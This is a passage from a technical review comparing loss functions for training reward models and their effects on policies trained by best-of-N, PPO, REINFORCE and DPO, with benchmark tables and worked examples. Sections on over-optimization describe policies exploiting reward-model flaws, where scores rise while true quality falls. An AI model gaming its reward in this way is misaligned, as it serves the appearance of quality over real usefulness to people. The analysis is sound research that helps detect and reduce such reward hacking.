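Some training prompts also overlapped with the test. RewardBench's maintainers told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in the group's dataset might match prompts in the benchmark. After the group removed them and retrained with early stopping, the 27-billion-parameter model's score rose from 93.8% to 94.3%. Its Chat-Hard score fell by 1.5 points and its Reasoning score rose by 2.0. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, only 42 prompts overlapped, and removing them lowered the score from 93.7% to 93.3%. If overlap had inflated the scores, both should have fallen. The matches were between prompts rather than answers, so a model could not simply memorise which answer wins. The 0.4-point drop after removing 42 prompts looks like training noise, and it is as large as many of the differences between losses.

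### Why strength weights helped one group

Compared with the standard loss, strength weights raised the score of NVIDIA's model by 1.2 points when training started from the language model and by 1.0 when it started from the regression model. The two comparisons use the same pairs and the same test, so they are not fully independent, but both gains exceed the likely sampling error. The regression model scored 93.0 before any training on preference pairs. Further training with the standard loss lowered its score to 92.7, an additive margin left it at 93.0, and strength weights raised it to 93.7.

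Most of the improvement was in the Chat-Hard score, which rose by 3.2 points in the first comparison and 2.8 in the second. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, strength weights lowered the Chat-Hard score by 2.0 points on one model and 4.1 on the other, but barely changed the overall scores.

The most likely explanation is what the strength values mean. NVIDIA's annotators compared the two answers directly, and one reason to choose "much better" was that only one answer followed all the instructions. Much of Chat-Hard comes from LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instructions. Repeating the strongest preferences therefore trains the model more on the skill that Chat-Hard measures.

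Xie and colleagues instead used the difference between two answers' ratings as the margin. Unified-Feedback combines datasets from several sources, so a two-point difference may not mean the same thing across them. The researchers suspect that margin-based training can overfit to noisy strength values.

Two further experiments in *HelpSteer2-Preference* fit this explanation. In the first, the researchers derived both the preference and its strength from older helpfulness ratings, which annotators had given to each answer separately. The model trained with the scaled loss scored only 92.9, slightly below the regression model it started from. But the regression model had already learned from the same ratings, so the pairs may have added little new information.

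In the second experiment, the researchers kept the disputed pairs, whose ratings were widely spread. The score of the model trained with the scaled loss fell from 93.7 to 92.7. This erased the gain from weighting by preference strength, since the standard loss had also scored 92.7 on the clean data. The researchers did not train with the standard loss on the disputed pairs, so it is unclear whether these pairs harm a weighted loss more than an unweighted one.

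Additive margins did worse with both kinds of ratings. They gained 0 and 0.3 points with NVIDIA's ratings and lost 1.0 and 1.1 points with Unified-Feedback's. Llama 2's developers had gained about half a point with an additive margin. The rating scale may partly explain the worse results, since a difference of several rating points makes a very large margin unless the developer rescales it.

### A comparison on role-play

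*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares losses on 500 role-play questions from outside RewardBench, each with five to ten answers. The overall score averages four measures: pairwise accuracy, how often the top-scoring answer is good, how often it is at least not bad, and how often the lowest-scoring answer is bad.

Besides the standard loss and strength weights, the paper tests a loss of its own. The network gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer's rating is higher than the rejected answer's, if both are drawn at random. If the chosen answer is certain to get an 8 and the rejected one is equally likely to get a 6 or a 9, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. An extended version also learns from labels that mark each answer as good, normal or bad. With a 7-billion-parameter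 model, the overall scores were:

| Loss | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise cross-entropy | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Strength weight | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal loss | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal loss with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Strength weights raised scores by 0.7 and 1.6 points in the two settings. The weights come from experts' labels, so this is consistent with the idea that careful strength information helps. But the differences are small for a test of 500 questions, where a measure near 50%, such as how often the top answer is good, has a standard error of 2.2 points. Adding general preference pairs to the training data raised the score of the model trained with the standard loss by 2.8 points, more than strength weights did in either setting.

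The plain ordinal loss did as well as strength weights without using strength labels. With a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the ordinal loss with the standard loss lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks tested. The loss may not be the only cause, because the ordinal model computes its ratings from the language model's existing predictions for the digits 1 to 9, whereas a standard reward model has to learn a new scalar head.

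### Changing the data instead

All three groups that used RewardBench also changed the training data while keeping the loss the same:

| Model | Change in the training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | from a public mixture of 700,000 pairs to 378,000 pairs from other datasets | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 27B | filtering the 378,000 pairs down to 80,000 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| Llama 70B | keeping pairs with widely spread ratings | 93.7 | 92.7 |
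| Llama 70B | also using all ratings instead of the three most similar | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| Gemma 2B | from Unified-Feedback to Skywork pairs | 72.3 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3B | from Unified-Feedback to Skywork pairs | 75.2 | 80.3 |

The largest of these changes add five or six points, several times the effect of any reasonable change to the pairwise loss. The results for the two small models are the cleanest, because both datasets contain 80,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues trained on the 700,000 pairs using the recipe of that dataset's developers, so the difference there may not be due entirely to the data.

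Choosing a good dataset matters much more than choosing a loss, but refining a dataset that is already good matters about as much as using reliable strength ratings well. Filtering the Skywork pairs added 1.2 points. The NVIDIA researchers lost 1.4 points when they undid two cleaning steps, and their strength weights added 1.0 to 1.2 points.

Part of the data's effect may also come from its similarity to the benchmark. When the training set shrank from 700,000 pairs to 80,000, the 27-billion-parameter model's Chat-Hard score rose by 20 points, which accounts for most of the overall gain. GPT-4 supplied the labels for part of Chat-Hard, and it also judged about 8,500 of the pairs in the Skywork dataset. The NVIDIA researchers compared their best model with this Skywork model on each part of Chat-Hard. The Skywork model led by at most 2.2 points on the parts labeled by people and by 11 to 19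 points on those labeled by GPT-4.

After the release, Liu and colleagues filtered their pairs again with several language models and reached 96.3% with 66,000 pairs. Adding 20,000 selected pairs raised the score to 96.8%. They withheld these reward models for further testing, partly because they could not tell whether the scores reflected better rewards or overfitting to the benchmark.

A lead of half a point for one loss on RewardBench is very weak evidence that it would also lead on another benchmark, since rankings can reverse even between models trained with the same kind of loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists results for two such models, the Skywork model and a Bradley-Terry reward model from DeepSeek, each with 27 billion parameters. On RewardBench, the Skywork model leads by 93.8% to 81.7%. On PPE, which tests preferences and correctness separately,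 it scores 56.6% on both parts, while DeepSeek's model scores 68.3% and 66.7%. None of the loss comparisons in this section uses the newer benchmarks RewardBench 2 or RM-Bench.

### What open reward models use now

Scalar reward models still usually use the standard loss, which Xie and colleagues (2026) call the standard objective for learning from pairs. AdaJudge is an exception because it uses a focal factor and a strength weight.

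In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used plain pairwise cross-entropy to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model that can also judge answers about images. They trained it on about 190,000 pairs. It scored 90.1% on RewardBench, the highest of the similarly sized multimodal models they tested.

They worked mostly on the preference pairs. They discarded ties and low-confidence preferences, trained a preliminary reward model on the rest, and used it to score the dataset. When the chosen answer scored poorly, or only slightly better than the rejected one, they had GPT-4o write a new chosen answer. A margin trains the model to widen the gap between two scores, whereas this procedure is meant to make the answers themselves differ more. It makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the close pairs from which a reward model could learn fine distinctions.

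## What the choice of loss does to the trained policy

Most comparisons of loss functions measure only the reward model's accuracy, although developers want a better policy. A loss can affect the policy by changing how the reward model ranks answers, so that a different one scores highest. It can also change the gaps between scores without changing the ranking.

### When the spacing of scores matters

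Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so the spacing between them makes no difference. The spacing matters in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β.

Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally likely under the reference policy, and 75% of annotators prefer A. At β = 1, the best policy writes A with probability σ(d), where d is A's score minus B's. If each reward model reaches the lowest point of its own loss, the results are:

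| Loss | Best gap | Policy's share of A at β = 1 | β that restores a share of 75% | β that gives 95% when 95% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.10 | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.41 | 60% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Soft target of 0.9 | 0.85 | 70% | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Constant margin of 3 | 3.70 | 98% | 3.37 | 2.00 |

The annotators' preference rate gives a common point of comparison, though a policy need not match it. At β = 1, switching from the standard loss to the margin loss produces a policy that almost always writes A, while switching to the focal loss produces one closer to the reference policy. Either change could be mistaken for an effect of the loss on quality when only the strength of the penalty has changed.

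Retuning β removes the difference for the focal loss, because the same value works at both preference rates. No single value works at both rates for the margin, because it stretches the gaps unevenly. With β at 3.37, the policy would write A 75% of the time in the first case, but only 85% of the time when 95% of annotators prefer it.

Reward scales can differ widely in practice. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave RewardBench answers scores between −33.5 and 2.7. The researchers' regression models learned to predict ratings from 0 to 4 and typically stay within that range. A penalty that works for a policy trained on one scale could be far too weak or too strong on the other.

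Some training algorithms, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), rescale the rewards. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the mean score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 0, 10 and 20. This cancels a uniform stretch of the scores but not an uneven one. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41, so training now discourages the middle answer about three-quarters as strongly as the worst one. The division also enlarges trivial differences, since scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 give the same result as 0, 1 and 2.

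Subtracting the mean without dividing preserves the scale of the rewards. The version of REINFORCE in *HelpSteer2-Preference* samples four answers and subtracts the average reward of the other three from each answer's reward. For scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1, the best answer's signal is 2.67 before the KL penalty. Doubling the scores doubles this signal to 5.33.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

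To isolate the effect of the loss, an experiment must train two reward models from the same base network, on the same preference pairs and with the same amount of tuning. It must then train the policies from the same starting point, with the same prompts and algorithm, and evaluate them with a judge independent of both reward models.

Using the same β for every reward model mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of the reward scale. A developer can instead tune β separately for each reward model, or compare the quality of the policies at equal KL divergence from the reference. The results should also include answer length, because judges often favour longer answers.

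Repeated runs are also necessary because two reward models trained with the same loss can differ by a point or more on RewardBench, and policy training adds more randomness. Few researchers repeat runs because doing so takes so much compute. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, training a Bradley-Terry reward model took 8 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, and training a policy with REINFORCE took 64. Three losses with three runs each would need 72 machine-hours for the reward models and 576 for the policies, before any tuning of β.

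Comparing reward models with best-of-N takes much less compute, because the researcher generates the candidate answers once and every model scores the same set. Differences in reward scale also don't affect which answer is chosen, so the test measures only how each model orders the answers.

### Why accuracy is a weak guide

Accuracy ignores the spacing that reinforcement learning responds to. Take a simple policy that stores one number, a logit, for each possible answer and converts the logits into probabilities. The slope of the average score with respect to an answer's logit is

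probability of the answer × (its score − the average score).

Suppose three answers are equally likely. If one reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, the slopes are −0.33, 0 and 0.33. If another scores them 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the slopes are ten times smaller. Both models rank the answers perfectly, but at the same learning rate the policy learns much more slowly from the second. In general, the length of the vector of slopes never exceeds the standard deviation of the scores over the policy's own answers.

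Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a related result for language models. If a reward model's scores for the policy's answers have low variance, the objective is nearly flat and training is slow, however accurate the reward model is. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore do worse than a less accurate one with higher variance. The variance also depends on which answers the policy writes, so the same reward model can work well for training one language model and poorly for another. Their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the theory.

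A developer can correct a uniformly low variance by multiplying all the scores by a constant. A reward model is harder to correct if it separates good answers from terrible ones but scores all of a competent policy's answers about the same. Such a model can do very well on a benchmark that contrasts good answers with terrible ones.

This is one reason a margin might help a policy without raising accuracy. Under the standard loss, the best gap for a 60% preference is 14% as wide as the gap for a 95% preference. With a constant margin of 3, it is 39% as wide. Pairs of close answers therefore supply more of the variance. Annotators also disagree most on these pairs, so the larger signal may contain more noise. Only an experiment can show which effect is stronger.

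*RewardBench 2* compared reward models' benchmark scores with their results in best-of-N selection and in training with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The scores tracked best-of-N results closely but were a less reliable guide to PPO results. A reward model built on a different base model from the policy's could score well on the benchmark and still train a poor policy. A small gain in accuracy from a new loss is therefore some evidence of better best-of-N selection but only weak evidence of a better trained policy.

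### Over-optimization in best-of-N

Over-optimization occurs when the reward score keeps rising while true quality falls. A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs can fail to reveal this. If score and quality are jointly normally distributed, an accuracy of a corresponds to a correlation between them of sin(π(a − ½)), which is 0.59 at 70% accuracy and 0.64 at 72%.

The highest score among 400 answers is on average about 2.97 standard deviations above the mean. The selected answer's true quality is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean if the reward model is 70% accurate, and 1.89 if it is 72% accurate. Two percentage points of accuracy therefore increase the gain in quality by about 8%. Quality never falls as the number of answers grows.

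Suppose that 1% of the policy's answers are bad but score higher than all the others because of a flaw in the reward model. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. A user who receives the highest-scoring of four samples gets one of these bad answers 4% of the time. With 400 samples, this rises to 98%.

Experiments usually measure true quality with a gold reward model, a stronger model that takes the place of human judges. This design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Xie and colleagues used it to compare the 2-billion-parameter reward models they had trained on 80,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, they drew between 1 and 402 answers, let each reward model select one, and averaged the gold scores of the selected answers.

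They convert the number of samples into a distance from the original policy with the formula

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 0 for a single sample, 2.0 for 19 samples and 5.0 for 402. Because of the logarithm, each additional unit of distance from the policy requires almost three times as many samples.

Reward models trained with NormBT, which gives more weight to pairs with similar representations, selected answers with higher gold scores than models trained with the standard loss, additive margins, strength weights or label smoothing. Adding NormBT's weights to each of the other losses also improved the selections. The improvement was largest for label smoothing. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the gradients on similar answers, which are already small. Smoothing shrinks them further, and NormBT's weights enlarge them again. Adding the weights also raised label smoothing's RewardBench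 score from 70.0% to 73.5%.

This is the cleanest comparison of losses on a downstream use among the experiments here, because the base network, the pairs and the candidate answers were the same. An important weakness is that the gold model, a 7-billion-parameter network, was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, the source of the training pairs. If the labels in that collection favour long answers, the gold model probably does too, and a loss that learns the bias well will get higher gold scores. Xie and colleagues report these scores only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. They did not train a policy, which they name as a more comprehensive test for future work.

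Li and colleagues ran a similar test of APLOT, which sets larger margins for pairs that the reward model finds hard to separate. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on 40,000 Skywork pairs and used them to select answers from 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They used 300 prompts unlike those in the training data, with up to 405 samples per prompt.

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gold scores of several baselines levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 2, which corresponds to about 19 samples. APLOT's gold scores kept rising up to the largest number of samples. This is direct evidence that the training method can affect over-optimization even when the reward models are trained on the same pairs.

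The gold model was Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the Skywork dataset, so the shared source is again a problem. With only 300 prompts, a small decline in a curve could also be sampling error. Li and colleagues say that for a good reward model, both its own scores and the gold scores should rise as N grows. Only the gold scores are informative, because the reward model always selects the answer it scores highest, so its own score for the selected answer can't fall as samples are added.

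### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can over-optimize because of the scale of the reward model's scores, which doesn't affect best-of-N. Suppose the reference policy produces an answer that exploits the reward model 1% of the time, and the reward model scores it 3 points above all other answers. At β = 1, the best policy produces it 17% of the time. If a different loss doubles every score, the gap becomes 6 points and the share rises to 80%, even though the reward model's ranking, and therefore its accuracy, is the same.

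Hong and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, come closest to a matched test. They attribute over-optimization mainly to hidden states whose overall size varies too much between answers. To counter this, they add a term to the standard loss that pushes the scores in each batch to sum to zero, which discourages extreme values. Policies trained against reward models with this term agreed better with a gold preference model than policies trained against reward models without it. For reinforcement learning with 8-billion-parameter reward models, they report a win rate 7% higher on a chat benchmark and answers 40% shorter.

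This is evidence that changing the training objective can improve a policy, but it is weaker evidence about margins, strength weights or focal factors. Those reshape the loss as a function of the reward gap, whereas the extra term constrains the level of the scores, which does not affect the gap. The extra term resembles the penalty that kept InternLM2's scores between −5 and 5.

Li and colleagues also used PPO to train two policies on 20,000 instruction examples, one with an APLOT reward model and the other with Skywork's reward model of the same size. Both policies started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without earlier preference training. The starting model averaged 55.7 across nine benchmarks, the policy trained with Skywork's reward model 56.9, and the policy trained with APLOT 58.6.

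The comparison does not isolate the loss, because Li and colleagues did not train the Skywork model. The right control would have been a reward model trained with their own recipe and the standard loss. They also used the default settings of their PPO software for both policies. If the two reward models have different score scales, the effective KL penalties may have differed too.

APLOT's average advantage of 1.6 points is sensitive to a few tests, with HumanEval and IFEval accounting for 1.1 points of it. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, APLOT's policy solved ten more than the other policy. That is a difference of 6 percentage points, but a single score near 60% on this test has a standard error of almost 4. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, APLOT's policy was 3.9 points ahead. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it was 3.2 points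 behind.

Most of these benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or reasoning, which reward models for chat may hardly affect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with REINFORCE. The model's score rose by 29 points on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, but by only 0.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and it fell by 0.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A comparison of losses should therefore include benchmarks that measure how well a policy answers open-ended requests.

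*HelpSteer2-Preference* used three such benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 compares answers to 805 simple instructions with those of a GPT-4 model and corrects the win rate for length. Arena Hard makes a similar comparison on its difficult requests. MT-Bench has 80 two-part conversations, which a judge scores from 1 to 10. GPT-4 models act as judges in all three. The results of online training, in which the policy generates new answers for the reward model to score, were:

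| Training | Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | MT-Bench | Mean answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 38.1 | 55.7 | 8.22 | 1,729 |
| PPO | Older regression model | 38.2 | 49.3 | 8.71 | 1,506 |
| PPO | Best model, strength-weighted loss | 43.8 | 58.6 | 8.74 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | Best model, strength-weighted loss | 57.6 | 85.0 | 8.98 | 2,200 |

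The researchers did not repeat these runs with the standard loss or an additive margin, so we can't tell from the table whether strength weights improve a policy. The two PPO rows differ by 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 9.3 on Arena Hard, which suggests that the reward model matters. But the older reward model also had a different base model and learned from ratings instead of preferences. The researchers had also improved their best model by extrapolation, which moves the parameters further in the direction they moved during training. Its PPO run had two rounds, while the run with the older reward model had one because a second round did not help.

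With the reward model held fixed, replacing PPO with REINFORCE added 13.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 26.4 on Arena Hard. REINFORCE also reached higher reward model scores during training. The researchers attribute the difference to PPO's use of a separately trained network to estimate the expected reward, which can introduce bias, while their version of REINFORCE compares several actual answers. PPO was also so unstable that they saved the policy every two steps and searched five learning rates, five KL penalties and three batch sizes.

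That change is much larger than any difference between pairwise losses in these experiments. A single PPO run is therefore a poor way to compare losses. If one reward model happens to suit the chosen settings better, the result may reflect PPO's instability more than the quality of the rewards.

### A reward model as a labeller for DPO

Fang and colleagues instead used their role-play reward models to create preference data for DPO. The reward models scored answers that six language models had written to the same dialogues, and the policies trained on 6,864 dialogues. Ordinary DPO depends only on which answer is chosen and which is rejected, so the spacing of the reward model's scores does not directly affect the loss.

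They compared rewards from the standard loss with rewards from the adaptive margin, which depends on how likely the network finds each answer as text. On CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play benchmark, and RolePlayEval, their own benchmark with GPT-4o as judge, the average scores were:

| Policy and benchmark | Before DPO | Standard loss | Adaptive margin | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, CharacterEval | 3.25 | 3.26 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
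| 7B, RolePlayEval (Chinese) | 3.87 | 3.76 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| 7B, RolePlayEval (English) | 3.83 | 3.73 | 3.86 | 3.91 |
| 32B, CharacterEval | 3.31 | 3.51 | 3.73 | 3.75 |
| 32B, RolePlayEval (Chinese) | 3.95 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 4.07 |
| 32B, RolePlayEval (English) | 3.90 | 4.04 | 4.08 | 4.10 |

The reward model with the adaptive margin did better in every row, and the additional unlabelled data in the complete system made little difference. However, that reward model also has a next-token loss, so the experiment supports the combination but can't show how much each part contributed.

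The weak results of the standard loss can also be explained by its reward models, which were not much better than guessing and so probably ranked many of the DPO pairs the wrong way round. Training the 7-billion-parameter policy on those pairs left the CharacterEval score unchanged and lowered the score for conversational ability from 3.69 to 3.57. Fang and colleagues call this a seesaw effect, in which some abilities improve at the expense of others. A large gain over a nearly random labeller does not imply a similar gain over a reward model that already works well.

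The adaptive margin helped much more on CharacterEval than on RolePlayEval. Two of CharacterEval's three categories are attractiveness and consistency with the character's background, which the reward models learned to score. On RolePlayEval, which also covers empathy, diversity and fluency, the smaller policy trained with the adaptive margin ended only slightly above its starting point, or level with it in Chinese. Human evaluators compared the complete 32-billion-parameter system with three commercial models, but not with the policy trained on standard rewards.

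### Losses applied directly to the policy

DPO experiments can compare how different losses affect a policy without a separate reward model. They are a useful analogy for reinforcement learning with a reward model, but the DPO loss directly changes the policy's probabilities on a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the loss shapes the reward model's scores, and the policy is then trained to generate new answers that score highly.

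*HelpSteer2-Preference* contains the most direct comparison. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on their preference pairs with three DPO losses. They also ran ordinary DPO on the same prompts and answers with preferences inferred from the older helpfulness ratings:

| DPO loss | Source of the labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Direct comparisons | 40.4 | 52.8 | 8.66 |
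| Additive margin | Direct comparisons | 41.1 | 52.6 | 8.58 |
| Strength weight | Direct comparisons | 41.0 | 52.9 | 8.74 |
| Standard | Helpfulness ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 | 8.61 |

The three losses are indistinguishable on the first two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the scores differ by at most 0.7 points, and each has a standard error of about 1.7 points. On Arena Hard, they differ by at most 0.3 points, and each has a 95% confidence interval of almost 3 points in either direction. All three policies scored lower on Arena Hard than the starting model, which scored 55.7.

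The researchers conclude that strength weights performed best and take this as evidence for modelling preference strength. Only on MT-Bench is the lead clear enough to suggest that conclusion, and there it is 0.08 on a ten-point scale. But the researchers also used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoints to keep, and that selection could easily have produced the lead. Changing the source of the labels had a much larger effect, 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.1 on Arena Hard.

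The choice of β may have made the losses more alike. The researchers tried values of 0.01 and 0.001, and the smaller value worked best for the margin and the strength weight. At β = 0.001, even if training shifts the relative log-probability of a pair by 100, the implied reward gap is only 0.1. The gradient magnitudes then stay close to their starting values of about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for margins of 1, 2 and 3. The margin therefore works like a mild strength weight, and the distinction between easy and hard pairs almost disappears. A larger β might have separated the losses more, though the resulting policies could have been worse.

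Other DPO studies report clearer gains. FocalPO, which puts less weight on badly misranked pairs, beat ordinary DPO on two chat benchmarks. Kim and colleagues report that DPO with soft targets based on rating differences beat their baselines on MT-Bench. Both losses are worth trying for DPO, but neither result comes from a policy trained against a separate reward model, where a focal factor would affect the scores that the policy's optimiser acts on.

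The clearest reason to distrust accuracy, even within DPO, comes from Chittepu and colleagues, who set margins by comparing preferences with one another. Their iterative version, in which every pair appears equally often as the stronger preference, had by far the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback. But for the quality of the policy's answers, they recommend the random version, in which strong preferences appear more often.

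The paper attributes the trade-off to the iterative version's lower accuracy on strong preferences, which can reduce the policy's win rate. The random version's implied gaps also had the strongest correlation with the rating differences. The iterative version's correlation was nearly as strong when only the order of the gaps counted, but much weaker when their sizes counted too.

A small example shows how higher accuracy can go with worse choices. Suppose a test has 80 pairs whose answers differ in quality by 0.5 points and 20 pairs whose answers differ by 4 points. One model ranks 70% of the close pairs and 95% of the clear ones correctly, while another ranks 85% and 80% correctly:

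| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 84% |
| Close pairs ranked wrongly | 24 | 12 |
| Clear pairs ranked wrongly | 1 | 4 |
| Total quality lost by choosing the higher-scoring answer | 16 | 22 |

The second model is nine points more accurate, but its choices lose more quality because three additional mistakes on clear pairs lose as much quality as 24 on close ones. Chittepu and colleagues report accuracy separately for weak and strong preferences, which would reveal the problem before anyone trains a policy.
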